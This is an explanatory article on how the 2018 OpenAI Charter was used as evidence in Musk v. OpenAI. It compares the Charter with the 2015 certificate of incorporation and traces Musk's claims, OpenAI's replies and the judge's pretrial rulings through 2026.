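# The OpenAI Charter as Evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

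## What is the OpenAI Charter, and what was Musk suing over?

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, filed in 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, along with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who had founded it with him and others in 2015. Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had promised him a nonprofit that would develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity and share its technology openly. He said they broke that promise, which his lawyers called the "Founding Agreement", by turning OpenAI into a business closely tied to Microsoft. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and Musk lost after the jury found on 18 May that he had sued too late.

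Musk cited documents including the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018. It is easy to confuse with OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the legal filing that created the nonprofit in December 2015, because lawyers often call that kind of filing a "charter" too. The two documents differ in wording and even more in legal force.

### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI published the Charter on 9 April 2018, about two months after Musk left its board. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered it the next day as a "new company charter". In the introduction, OpenAI describes the Charter as the strategy it had refined over the previous two years, with feedback from people inside and outside the organization. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines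 AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI plans to try to build such systems itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so.

Four sets of commitments follow. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for the good of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The line in this part that matters most for a lawsuit is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of your own, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. OpenAI also expects to need "substantial resources" and says it will act to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

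The Charter's best-known pledge appears under "long-term safety". OpenAI was worried about a late race to AGI that left no time for precautions, so it committed to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. People often call this the "merge and assist" clause, although the word "merge" is not in the Charter. OpenAI used the word in 2019, when it announced its for-profit arm and said it was willing to merge with such an organization even if investors got little or nothing back. The Charter leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and gives only a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It doesn't name anyone to judge the odds or to decide which projects are value-aligned.

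OpenAI argues under "technical leadership" that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The last heading, "cooperative orientation", covers working with other institutions and providing public goods. In 2018 this included publishing most of OpenAI's research, but OpenAI warned in the same sentence that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

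The terms "nonprofit" and "open source" don't appear in the Charter, even though the suit was about an open-source nonprofit. A reader couldn't tell from the Charter what kind of legal entity OpenAI was or whether it meant to release its code.

The Charter was not a signed contract. OpenAI issued it in its own name and owed the commitments in it to no other party. Still, OpenAI treated it as more than publicity. Nine days after publication, Jack Clark of OpenAI attached it to testimony for a congressional hearing, where Clark (2018) wrote that it "governs how we as an organization approach our mission". According to Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, the 2019 term sheet for the new for-profit arm warned investors that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". That is probably the closest the Charter came to being part of a contract in those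 years, but that contract was with investors, and it limited what they could expect without promising anything to donors.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, alongside a newer statement of principles. On 26 April 2026, the day before jury selection, Altman (2026) set out five principles under the same mission in *Our principles*. He mentioned neither the Charter nor its pledge to stop competing, an omission Euronews (2026) noted when it compared the two texts. In the passage closest to that pledge, he expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but did not say whether the new list replaces the old one.

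### The certificate of 2015

The certificate of incorporation is a page and a half of dry legal language. Jonathan Levy, the incorporator, was the only person to sign it, and the Delaware Secretary of State received it on 8 December 2015. OpenAI later attached a copy to its California charity registration, the *Initial Registration Form* (2017).

Under Article Three, the corporation exists "exclusively for charitable and/or educational purposes", and specifically to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The resulting technology is to benefit the public, and the corporation "will seek to" make it open source for the public's good "when applicable". The corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person". Under Article Five, everything it owns is "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in Article Three, and none of its income or assets may ever benefit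 a director, an officer or any other private person. If the corporation dissolves, what remains after debts must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

The certificate contains both things missing from the Charter, nonprofit status and open source. Its open-source language is weak, though, because "will seek to" describes an effort and "when applicable" leaves somebody to decide when it applies. Neither article mentions for-profit subsidiaries, and the 2015 certificate doesn't contain the words "AGI" or "humanity". Those came later. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the articles as giving the charitable purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". This wording put the Charter's mission, almost word for word, into a document with legal force.

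### Why the filing binds and the statement does not

A nonprofit corporation is created when a state accepts its certificate of incorporation, which sets out the corporation's purpose. Its directors have a legal duty to run it for that purpose. Lawyers call an act outside a corporation's purpose or powers *ultra vires*, and Not For Private Gain argued that removing the nonprofit's control over OpenAI's business would be such an act. Changing the certificate requires a formal amendment, and OpenAI's bylaws give the corporation's members, who are its serving directors, a vote on it.

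The OpenAI Charter is a published statement of principles. OpenAI needed no official's approval to post it in 2018, and the text sets out no procedure for changing it. A court can still treat a public statement as evidence of what a company intended or led people to believe. But someone who wants to enforce the statement has to find a legal duty elsewhere and connect the statement to that duty.

An agreement signed in October 2025 shows the difference. OpenAI was then reorganizing its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the nonprofit's control. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit's board "shall cause" it to carry out its charitable purpose in accordance with the certificate. For the Charter, it agreed only that the new company "will publish" it, which does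 not clearly require the company to follow it. The memorandum also describes the Charter as the principles the company "will use" to pursue its mission, which would give a lawyer some basis for arguing that the company must follow it. Not For Private Gain later counted the stop-and-assist pledge as preserved "along with rest of the OpenAI Charter", which seems a generous reading.

The two documents are easy to confuse because both can be called a charter. When Musk first sued, WIRED reported in *Elon Musk Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for ‘Flagrant Breaches’ of Contract* that OpenAI pledges "in its founding charter" not to enable uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. That pledge comes from the 2018 Charter. OpenAI's founding document, the 2015 certificate of incorporation, contains nothing like it. A reader of WIRED's sentence would reasonably conclude that OpenAI had written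 the pledge into its incorporation papers. The 2025 memorandum also uses the word both ways, with "OpenAI Charter" in one paragraph and "Delaware charter", meaning incorporation papers, in another.

### How a donor can enforce a promise

The certificate binds OpenAI, but Musk could not necessarily enforce it. A professor of nonprofit law told Beaty and O'Brien (2024) that generally only a charity's directors or an attorney general can sue over its mission. In California, the Attorney General is primarily responsible for supervising whether charities comply with their articles. A donor who wants to sue in his own right therefore needs some further legal relationship with the charity, and the relationship he claims determines what a document has to prove.

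An express contract is an agreement whose terms the parties stated in writing or speech. To prove one, the donor has to show that both sides agreed to reasonably definite terms and that each gave something in exchange. The best evidence is a single signed document, though a string of emails can be enough if the terms are clear enough. The Charter is poorly suited to proving an express contract because it contains only OpenAI's commitments and requires nothing in return.

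An implied-in-fact contract is an agreement that a court infers from how people behaved. For example, a donor might give year after year on a shared understanding, while the recipient keeps taking the money and acting as if the understanding held. The agreement doesn't have to be written down, but documents matter as evidence of what each side thought it was. A public statement of principles could be useful evidence of that kind.

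Timing limits the Charter's usefulness as evidence. Musk put his contributions at more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020 (AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* gives about $38 million). The complaint dates roughly $35 million of that to 2016 and 2017, before the Charter existed. Musk cannot have relied on the Charter when he gave that money, so for those gifts it could only be later evidence of an understanding the parties already had.

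A charitable trust arises when a donor gives property for a charitable purpose that the recipient is legally bound to serve. The evidence has to show that the donor gave the property for a particular purpose and that the recipient accepted it on those terms. Otherwise it may be an ordinary donation, which the charity can use as its directors think best within its general purposes. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, saw this as the question that would decide the whole case. A law professor told the magazine that a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choices without a binding contract, which suggests that a trust claim still depends heavily on finding definite terms.

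In promissory fraud, one person makes a promise with no intention of keeping it, and another relies on it and suffers a loss. A document can prove that the promise existed, but proving that it was false when made usually takes other evidence, such as a private message or diary entry that contradicts it. According to Fortune (2024), it would be challenging for Musk to show a plan to defraud him at OpenAI's founding without clear evidence. The Charter provides little evidence of such a plan, because a company could have published the same text whether or not it was sincere.

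### The case in order

Musk first sued Altman, Brockman and several OpenAI entities on 29 February 2024 in San Francisco Superior Court. That suit made five claims, with breach of contract first. He dropped it and filed a new suit in federal court on 5 August 2024. The federal filing, *Complaint*, led with promissory fraud, added claims under RICO, the federal racketeering law, and listed breach of express contract sixth. OpenAI moved to dismiss in October.

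The *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) expanded the suit again on 14 November 2024, bringing 26 counts in 107 pages. It added Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, and Musk's AI company, xAI, as plaintiffs, and Microsoft as a defendant. The counts included express contract and antitrust claims, and the twentieth was for breach of charitable trust.

Most of that did not reach a jury. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have paused OpenAI's restructuring until trial. On 1 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the express contract claim and let the implied-in-fact contract and fraud claims go forward. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants'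 Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued in January 2026, addressed the claims OpenAI wanted ended without a trial, which were charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that fairly belongs to someone else).

Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. By then only two claims were left, according to AI Law Wiki, one of them breach of charitable trust. Musk testified the next day. He told the jurors, "It is not okay to steal a charity," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Testifies He’s Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman’s ‘Looting’* (2026). The verdict came three weeks later.

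## What did Musk say the Charter proved, and how did OpenAI answer?

In his February 2024 state court complaint, Musk used the OpenAI Charter as evidence that OpenAI had repeated, in 2018 and 2019, a promise he dated to 2015. He did not ask the court to enforce the Charter itself. OpenAI answered that it had never made the promise. The dates matter because Musk had given OpenAI about four-fifths of his total contribution before it published the Charter.

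### The promise Musk alleged

Musk's whole state suit rested on the "Founding Agreement", which he defined in paragraph 24. He alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had agreed that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity, not for a company trying to maximize shareholder profits. He alleged they had also agreed to make OpenAI's technology open source, with safety as the only acceptable reason for holding anything back, which ruled out secrecy for commercial gain. In paragraph 25 he cited the certificate of incorporation as one of the places where the agreement was in writing, but he did not mention the Charter, which OpenAI wrote more than two years later.

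The open-source half of the definition is hard to find in any document. The certificate's sentence about seeking to open source technology "when applicable" comes closest, but it contains no rule that only safety can justify secrecy. The published Charter supports Musk's safety exception better than his open-source rule, because OpenAI warned in it that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

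### How he used the Charter

In paragraph 32, Musk complained that OpenAI still claimed on its website that "its charter" was to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity, while it had in effect become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft. The lowercase "charter" may just mean "mission". Either way, Musk was accusing OpenAI of hypocrisy, which proves little about what anyone promised him.

Musk relied more on the Charter in paragraph 66. Under a heading about Altman and Brockman repeatedly reaffirming the Founding Agreement, he alleged that Altman sent him a draft of the Charter in April 2018 and asked for his feedback. He quoted the mission, the commitment to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, the "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and the promise to minimize conflicts of interest. These passages fit the part of the Founding Agreement about benefiting humanity, but none of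 them commits OpenAI to staying a nonprofit or open-sourcing its work. Musk also quoted OpenAI's expectation that it would need to "marshal substantial resources", which, if anything, gave him notice that OpenAI would soon seek much more money.

Nine paragraphs later, in paragraph 75, Musk wrote "sole" instead of "primary". He said that under "OpenAI's charter" the board has no fiduciary duties to shareholders and "its sole fiduciary duty is to humanity". The 2015 certificate contains nothing about fiduciary duties, so he was presumably paraphrasing the Charter, and he got it wrong, because a primary duty leaves room for lesser ones.

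The change mattered to Musk's account of November 2023, when the board fired Altman and reinstated him within days. Musk alleged that a lawyer for OpenAI warned director Helen Toner that the board could face claims for breaching its duties to investors. He countered that the board had never had any such duties. A "sole" duty to humanity would settle that argument in his favor, but a "primary" duty would still allow for lesser duties to investors.

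Musk's allegation about GPT-4 also fell short of the Charter's definition of AGI. He asked the court to declare that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. He took his definition from OpenAI's website, which used almost the same words as the Charter: a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". But he alleged that GPT-4 beat humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks". A system could do that without outperforming humans at most such work, and good exam scores don't make a system highly autonomous.

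### What the legal claims rested on

In the breach of contract claim, at paragraph 124, Musk gave the certificate and a June 2015 email exchange as examples of writings that recorded the Founding Agreement. He introduced them with "such as" and referred to communications over several years, so his lawyers could still have brought in the Charter, though they evidently didn't think it was one of their two best documents.

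The other four claims don't name the Charter either. One was promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it and lost out. Musk referred there only to repeated promises, "including in writing". The unfair competition and accounting claims were about how OpenAI solicited donations and used the money.

Musk based his claim for breach of fiduciary duty on a California statute rather than on the Charter's line about humanity. He read the statute as requiring OpenAI to use his contributions for the purposes for which he made them. The statute was probably the better basis, because he needed a duty owed to him, and the Charter describes one owed to humanity.

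### What changed in the federal complaints

Musk's lawyers withdrew the state suit without explanation one day before a hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss it, according to *Elon Musk’s chances against OpenAI look grim* (Hetzner, 2024). No judge had ruled on his use of the Charter.

Musk's federal complaint of August 2024 treated the Charter as a commitment that OpenAI had broken, whereas the state complaint had used it as evidence of an earlier promise. Musk accused Altman of causing the nonprofit to license its technology exclusively to Microsoft, contrary to its "black-letter commitments". He gave two examples of these: the certificate's ban on private benefit and the Charter's pledge to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Listing them together makes the Charter look more binding than it was, since only the certificate had legal force of its own. Applying the pledge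 also requires someone to judge when a concentration of power is undue and whether a license counts as enabling one.

Musk also restated what the founders had agreed in 2015. In the new version, he had offered money and help with recruiting on the condition that OpenAI would be a nonprofit that shared its research openly, "preventing its concentration", and put safety ahead of profit. The phrase about concentration sounds much like the 2018 Charter, but an email Musk sent in April 2016 is better evidence of a 2015 understanding than that later public statement. He wrote that the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why the founders had created OpenAI.

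Musk's account of 2017 to 2019 no longer included the April 2018 exchange. He went from the emails of September 2017 to OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft and then to the creation of the for-profit arm, without mentioning the draft Charter or the warning that OpenAI gave to investors. The shift from contract to fraud may explain the omission. Musk now accused Altman of a "long con", and a statement of principles that put humanity first is hard to use as evidence of a con without proof that Altman didn't mean it.

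*First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024), from November 2024, added separate claims for breach of fiduciary duty to Musk and for helping others breach their duties to OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk and Zilis sued partly on the nonprofit's behalf (a derivative action), which was a way around the problem that a charity's directors don't normally answer to its donors.

The Charter seems to have mattered less and less as evidence of what Musk's gifts were for. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists the material he submitted to show that he gave on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. The list covers June 2015 to September 2017 and his social media posts from 2023 and 2024, but includes nothing from 2018, when OpenAI published the Charter.

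### The donations against the calendar

The state complaint gives yearly figures for Musk's gifts, so readers can work out how much of the money the Charter could have influenced.

| Year | Gifts alleged by Musk | Before or after the Charter (April 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | over $15 million | before |
| 2017 | nearly $20 million | before |
| 2018 | about $3.5 million | unclear |
| 2019 | $3.48 million | after |
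| No year given | about $2 million | probably after |
| Total | more than $44 million | |

The $2 million is the difference between the total and the sum of the yearly figures. Musk made his last contribution in September 2020, so most of it probably arrived then. Roughly 80% of the total came in 2016 and 2017, before the Charter. At most $9 million came after the Charter, and the safer figure is about $5.5 million, because Musk did not say when in 2018 he gave that year's money. He left the board on 21 February 2018, seven weeks before OpenAI published the Charter, so he was an outside donor by the time it was published.

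Musk also made earlier contributions. He recruited Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first chief scientist, in December 2015 and leased the organization's first office. He counted this kind of help as part of what he gave in exchange for the Founding Agreement.

These dates make the Charter nearly useless to an express contract claim, because money already given can't have been given in exchange for a later promise. Promissory estoppel and fraud require reliance, so the Charter could support those claims only for the later gifts, and Musk would still have to show that he made them because of the Charter and wasn't simply continuing to give.

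For an implied-in-fact contract or a charitable trust, the Charter could in principle be evidence of the earlier understanding behind all $44 million of Musk's contributions. But that evidence is weaker the later the Charter came after the understanding. By April 2018, Musk had left and OpenAI's leaders had spent months arguing about its structure, so the Charter may have reflected what they thought then more than what they had agreed in 2015.

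### Who could enforce the term sheet

OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. It warned investors that the mission and the Charter's principles came before profit. This warning is Musk's strongest evidence about the Charter, because OpenAI put it in a business document. According to Musk, OpenAI also told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

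Musk was not one of those investors. After the announcement, he asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In general, only the parties to a contract and outsiders they intended it to benefit can enforce it. Musk did not claim to be such an outsider. His closest claim was that the public was the intended beneficiary of the Founding Agreement, a different alleged contract.

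The warning mostly protected OpenAI. If an investor complained about lost profits, the company that managed the partnership, which the nonprofit controlled, could cite the warning in its defense. An investor who sued to enforce the Charter would have been seeking a ruling that reduced their own profits.

The term sheet helps both sides. OpenAI could hardly dismiss the Charter as publicity after telling investors that its principles took precedence over their returns. But the wording also suggests that OpenAI might have some obligation to make a profit, since otherwise the principles would not need to take precedence over it. That fits "primary" better than "sole". OpenAI also told Musk in the March 2019 announcement that it had a for-profit arm, and by his own account he continued to support the nonprofit, contributing $3.48 million that year.

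In his later complaint, filed in August 2024, Musk made the 2019 structure harder to attack by conceding that using a for-profit entity to help a nonprofit raise funds causes "little concern" and calling the issue "one of degree". If some for-profit activity was acceptable, he needed evidence of the limit the founders had set, and the Charter doesn't specify one.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI disputed the Founding Agreement, which the Charter was supposed to reaffirm. On 6 March 2024, six days after Musk sued, it filed *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024), which asked the court to manage the case more closely. In a filing that month, its lawyers called the Founding Agreement "a fiction Musk has conjured", according to Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk*. They added that if the case reached discovery,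 the stage at which each side must hand over documents, the evidence would show that Musk had supported a for-profit OpenAI under his control.

OpenAI made the same charge publicly in a blog post in early March. It published some of the founders' emails and said that Musk had wanted "majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO" during talks in late 2017. According to Hetzner, OpenAI refused because it thought giving one person absolute control went against its mission, and Musk then suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla. In a longer timeline published in December 2024, OpenAI added that Musk had an aide register a public benefit corporation in September 2017 as the proposed new OpenAI.

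Musk partly conceded the point in the August complaint, saying that he had "briefly toyed" with using Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow" while keeping the nonprofit's mission. When OpenAI moved to dismiss that complaint in October 2024, its lawyers mocked the "carcass of the 'Founding Agreement'", saying Musk had put the term in lower case and moved it to the back. He did put it in lower case, but the second claim is unfair because he used the phrase on page 23 of a complaint of about 80 pages.

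Musk once wanted a for-profit, which makes him a less sympathetic plaintiff and suggests that he didn't think the founders had ruled one out forever in 2015. It doesn't prove that there was no agreement. People often try to renegotiate agreements they already have, and the talks about a for-profit failed, which left the nonprofit in place. Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax law professor, told Hetzner that Musk would have "a very strong case" if he could produce the Founding Agreement, but no one has produced a signed, binding document. Calderón Gómez also said Musk would do better to present himself as a cofounder who had signed such a document than as a donor.

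In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) stated that it had had "one mission" since December 2015, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. The Charter gives the same mission, so this statement supports Musk's argument that the Charter restated something older, at least on benefiting humanity. It does not help show that OpenAI had also committed to nonprofit status or open source.

### What the emails show

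Altman first raised the idea of a lab with Musk on 25 May 2015. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", but that the people working on it get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk can fairly cite the nonprofit structure in that proposal, and OpenAI can fairly cite the compensation. On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan, in which a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all." This exchange is the closest thing to an offer and acceptance in the case, and it supports a shared charitable purpose. The plan, as Musk quoted it, included no promise to open-source the technology and no rule against ever having a for-profit arm.

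An email exchange of 2 January 2016, which OpenAI published in the March 2024 post, is worse for Musk. Sutskever told him that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once someone had built it, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered, "Yup." He had given little or nothing by then, so OpenAI can argue that he made his donations knowing that the research might become secret. Musk's best response is that Sutskever was worried about reckless people using published work to build dangerous AI, and that he was suing over secrecy for profit, while his version of the agreement allowed secrecy for safety.

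The September 2017 exchange is Musk's best evidence on nonprofit status. After weeks of talks about a for-profit, he told the others, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would stop funding them until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk can fairly say that he made his future funding conditional and that Altman reassured him. By his account, Brockman and Sutskever also said they would continue with the nonprofit and spend the next year raising money for it. OpenAI can fairly say that Altman's enthusiasm was not a promise, and that nobody specified how long the commitment would last. Musk had also given a large part of the money before the exchange.

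Musk alleged that Altman asked for his views on the draft Charter in April 2018, but he did not say in the state complaint what he answered, or that he gave anything in return for the text. Even an approving reply would probably show only that he did not object to what OpenAI was about to publish. Musk can fairly use the exchange to show that Altman still valued his opinion after Musk left the board, and still described OpenAI's purpose to him in terms of humanity.

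A stronger point for OpenAI is that the published Charter doesn't mention nonprofit status. Seven months earlier, Musk had threatened to stop his funding unless the others kept OpenAI a nonprofit. If they had settled that dispute with a lasting promise, the Charter would have been an obvious place to record it. Musk could reply that the certificate already covered the promise and that the Charter was written for the public. That is plausible, but he would again be relying on the certificate.

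## What legal force did the judge give the Charter before trial?

Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave the OpenAI Charter no legal force in any of her three main rulings before trial. She didn't mention it when she refused Musk a preliminary injunction in March 2025, or when she ruled on the motions to dismiss two months later. When she sent the case to a jury in January 2026, she used the word "charter" once, while summarizing one of OpenAI's arguments. She never ruled that the Charter was unenforceable either, because the question didn't come up in that form.

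### The injunction ruling of March 2025

Musk asked for four orders. The one about the charity would have stopped OpenAI from turning the nonprofit into a for-profit or moving major assets out of it before trial. The others involved antitrust law and self-dealing by directors. On 4 March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused all four.

The test for a preliminary injunction is demanding. A plaintiff must show that he is likely to win, that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of fairness favors him, and that the order would serve the public interest. Federal courts in California also accept "serious questions" about the merits in place of likely success, if the hardships tip sharply toward the plaintiff and he still meets the irreparable harm and public interest conditions.

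Musk's likelihood of winning depended on whether his gifts had created a contract or a charitable trust. Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that, beyond the emails he submitted, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists". Her list of his evidence did not include the Charter, so she did not assess how strongly it supported his claim.

The judge called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", which wasn't enough for an injunction. In Musk's favor, she found the emails "highly suggestive" and noted that Altman and Brockman had reassured him when he seemed upset. She also rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence they had solicited his money subject to commitments. But evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself weighed against him.

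The rest of the test depended on the charity's purpose, which the judge took from the certificate of incorporation. She quoted the 2015 lines about public benefit, open source and private gain, although OpenAI had amended the certificate in April 2020 to include the Charter's mission. OpenAI (2025) later told the court that the corporation now seeks to "distribute" its technology, where the original text had "open source". The older version was probably the better guide to Musk's gifts, because he had given nearly all of the money before the amendment.

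The judge thought fairness would "certainly tip" toward Musk if a trust existed. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes irreparable harm, since donors to nonprofits get tax deductions. But she remarked that Musk's offer that February of about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

In a footnote, the judge found that Musk had standing to bring the claim as a settlor, the person who creates a trust. OpenAI had objected that he no longer had any connection with the organization. Older trust law would have supported the objection, but she followed what she called "the modern trend" of letting settlors sue over charitable trusts they created. Musk's standing came from giving the money, so he didn't need the Charter to establish it.

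She also offered an early trial, in the fall of 2025, on the trust claim and possibly the related contract claims. She warned that the whole case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028.

Some observers saw the injunction ruling as a partial win for Musk. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), Grundfest of Stanford took the judge to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence. The podcaster Rob Wiblin thought she seemed "very sympathetic to Musk", and the commentator Lovely thought she had gone out of her way to signal that the core claim could have merit. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* quotes Wiblin and Lovely and questions their reading.

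Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the other parts of the test depended on the first, so her sympathetic remarks about fairness and the public interest hold only if there was a trust, which she had not found. She accepted Musk's standing for purposes of the motion and left the existence of the trust uncertain, although Lovely described standing as the uncertain part. Musk had got past an obstacle that stops most donors and had been offered an early trial, but he had only an even chance on the merits.

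### The former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025, with the motions to dismiss still pending, twelve former OpenAI employees asked through Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig to file an amicus brief, an argument from people outside the case, in support of letting the suit proceed. According to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025), they argued that removing the nonprofit's control would contradict OpenAI's founding mission and its "charter commitments".

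The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, most of them on safety or policy. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that, according to their brief, OpenAI had used its nonprofit governance as a recruiting tool, especially with people worried about AI safety. The brief also said the Charter's commitment to humanity had been central to their own decisions to join, and some people had reportedly turned down offers from Google and Anthropic. A less reliable source, All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition*, adds that the brief said OpenAI took the Charter's commitments seriously internally and presented them to staff as binding.

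They also argued that the restructuring OpenAI was then planning would leave it unable to credibly pledge to stop competing with a safer project and help it. The for-profit company would take over operational control. According to the brief, its shareholders would gain from doing the opposite of what the pledge requires, and would want to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety". This is a good argument about incentives, though it doesn't show that anyone could have enforced the pledge under the old structure.

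One of the twelve, Todor Markov, was much harsher about the Charter in a declaration filed with the brief. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he had concluded the Charter was a "smoke screen" for attracting and keeping idealistic staff, "while providing no real check on OpenAI's growth". Markov reached this view after deciding that Altman had lied to employees about agreements that barred departing staff from criticizing the company. He worked at Anthropic by then, which might suggest bias, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment on the allegations about Altman, but said its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and its mission would stay the same.

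The Charter probably could not have been both binding inside OpenAI and no real check on it, unless its status changed over time or staff believed in it more than their leaders did. Either account might have helped Musk. If OpenAI treated the Charter as binding, that supports the existence of a promise, and if the Charter was a smoke screen, that supports fraud. But both accounts concern what OpenAI told its employees from 2018 on, and Musk had to prove what OpenAI told him, mostly before then.

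Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. In a footnote to her ruling of 1 May, she wrote that it contained "factual assertions" and didn't help her with the legal issues. Her refusal had more to do with the stage of the case than with the Charter. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so she rarely needs evidence from anyone else.

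### The motions to dismiss

When a claim survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff has adequately alleged it but still has to prove it. Most of Musk's main claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman survived dismissal in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Claim | Result, 1 May 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | dismissed | emails from 2015 to 2019 did not amount to one |
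| Implied-in-fact contract | went forward | Musk adequately alleged an agreement shown by conduct |
| Charitable trust | went forward | the judge had already refused to dismiss it in March |
| Fraud | went forward | Musk alleged promises of nonprofit status that the defendants meant to break |
| Constructive fraud (misleading someone to whom you owe a special duty) | went forward | a contract or trust could create the duty |
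| Unjust enrichment | went forward | it rested on the same alleged conduct as the contract and fraud claims |
| Breach of fiduciary duty to the nonprofit | dismissed | Musk and Zilis could not sue on its behalf |
| False advertising under California law | dismissed | Musk had not relied on OpenAI's public statements |

Both sides agreed that there was no single document setting out an express contract. Musk argued that his emails with the defendants formed a contract when taken together, but the judge disagreed. She didn't discuss the messages individually, so her ruling doesn't show how she viewed the draft Charter that, by Musk's account, Altman sent him in April 2018.

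The implied-in-fact claim survived because it relied on conduct rather than words. Musk had to describe the conduct that implied an agreement, how he had kept his side, how OpenAI had broken its side and how this had harmed him. The judge thought he had done so. She cited paragraphs of his complaint and named no documents.

The judge's false advertising ruling comes closest to addressing the Charter, although she didn't name it there either. Musk had complained about statements on OpenAI's website, including one from December 2015 about benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But according to his complaint, he had agreed to fund the project in June 2015, and his exhibits showed he had helped write the December statements. He would need to identify public statements he hadn't helped write. The Charter might have qualified, since he had left the board by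 the time it came out, but Altman had allegedly asked for his feedback on the draft. Musk would also have had to show that he gave money because of the Charter.

OpenAI also argued that the fraud claim was too late, because the deadline was three years and Altman had emailed Musk about the for-profit arm in 2019. The judge declined to decide that yet. She wrote that the 2019 email did not relate to the nonprofit itself, which was the subject of the alleged promises.

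### The implied contract claim disappears

No judge or jury decided whether there was an implied contract. Gonzalez Rogers ordered Musk to choose between his implied contract claim and unjust enrichment, and he chose unjust enrichment on 9 October 2025. Eight days later, OpenAI wrote in its motion for summary judgment that he had "jettisoned his lead contract claim entirely".

This removed the claim that the Charter was probably best suited to support. The idea of an agreement partly survived, since the judge later described the unjust enrichment claim as resting on an alleged "implied agreement" that OpenAI had failed to honor. But Musk was now asking for restitution of a benefit and could no longer ask a jury to find a breach of contract.

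### OpenAI's use of the Charter

OpenAI filed the Charter as Exhibit 3 to its summary judgment motion, alongside the two versions of the certificate. It was answering Musk's lawyers, who had cited "its charter" in a letter to the court as one of the grounds for his standing as a settlor. OpenAI said that the only restrictions the lawyers could identify on his gifts matched the commitments it had made to everyone in the certificate, the Charter and other public documents.

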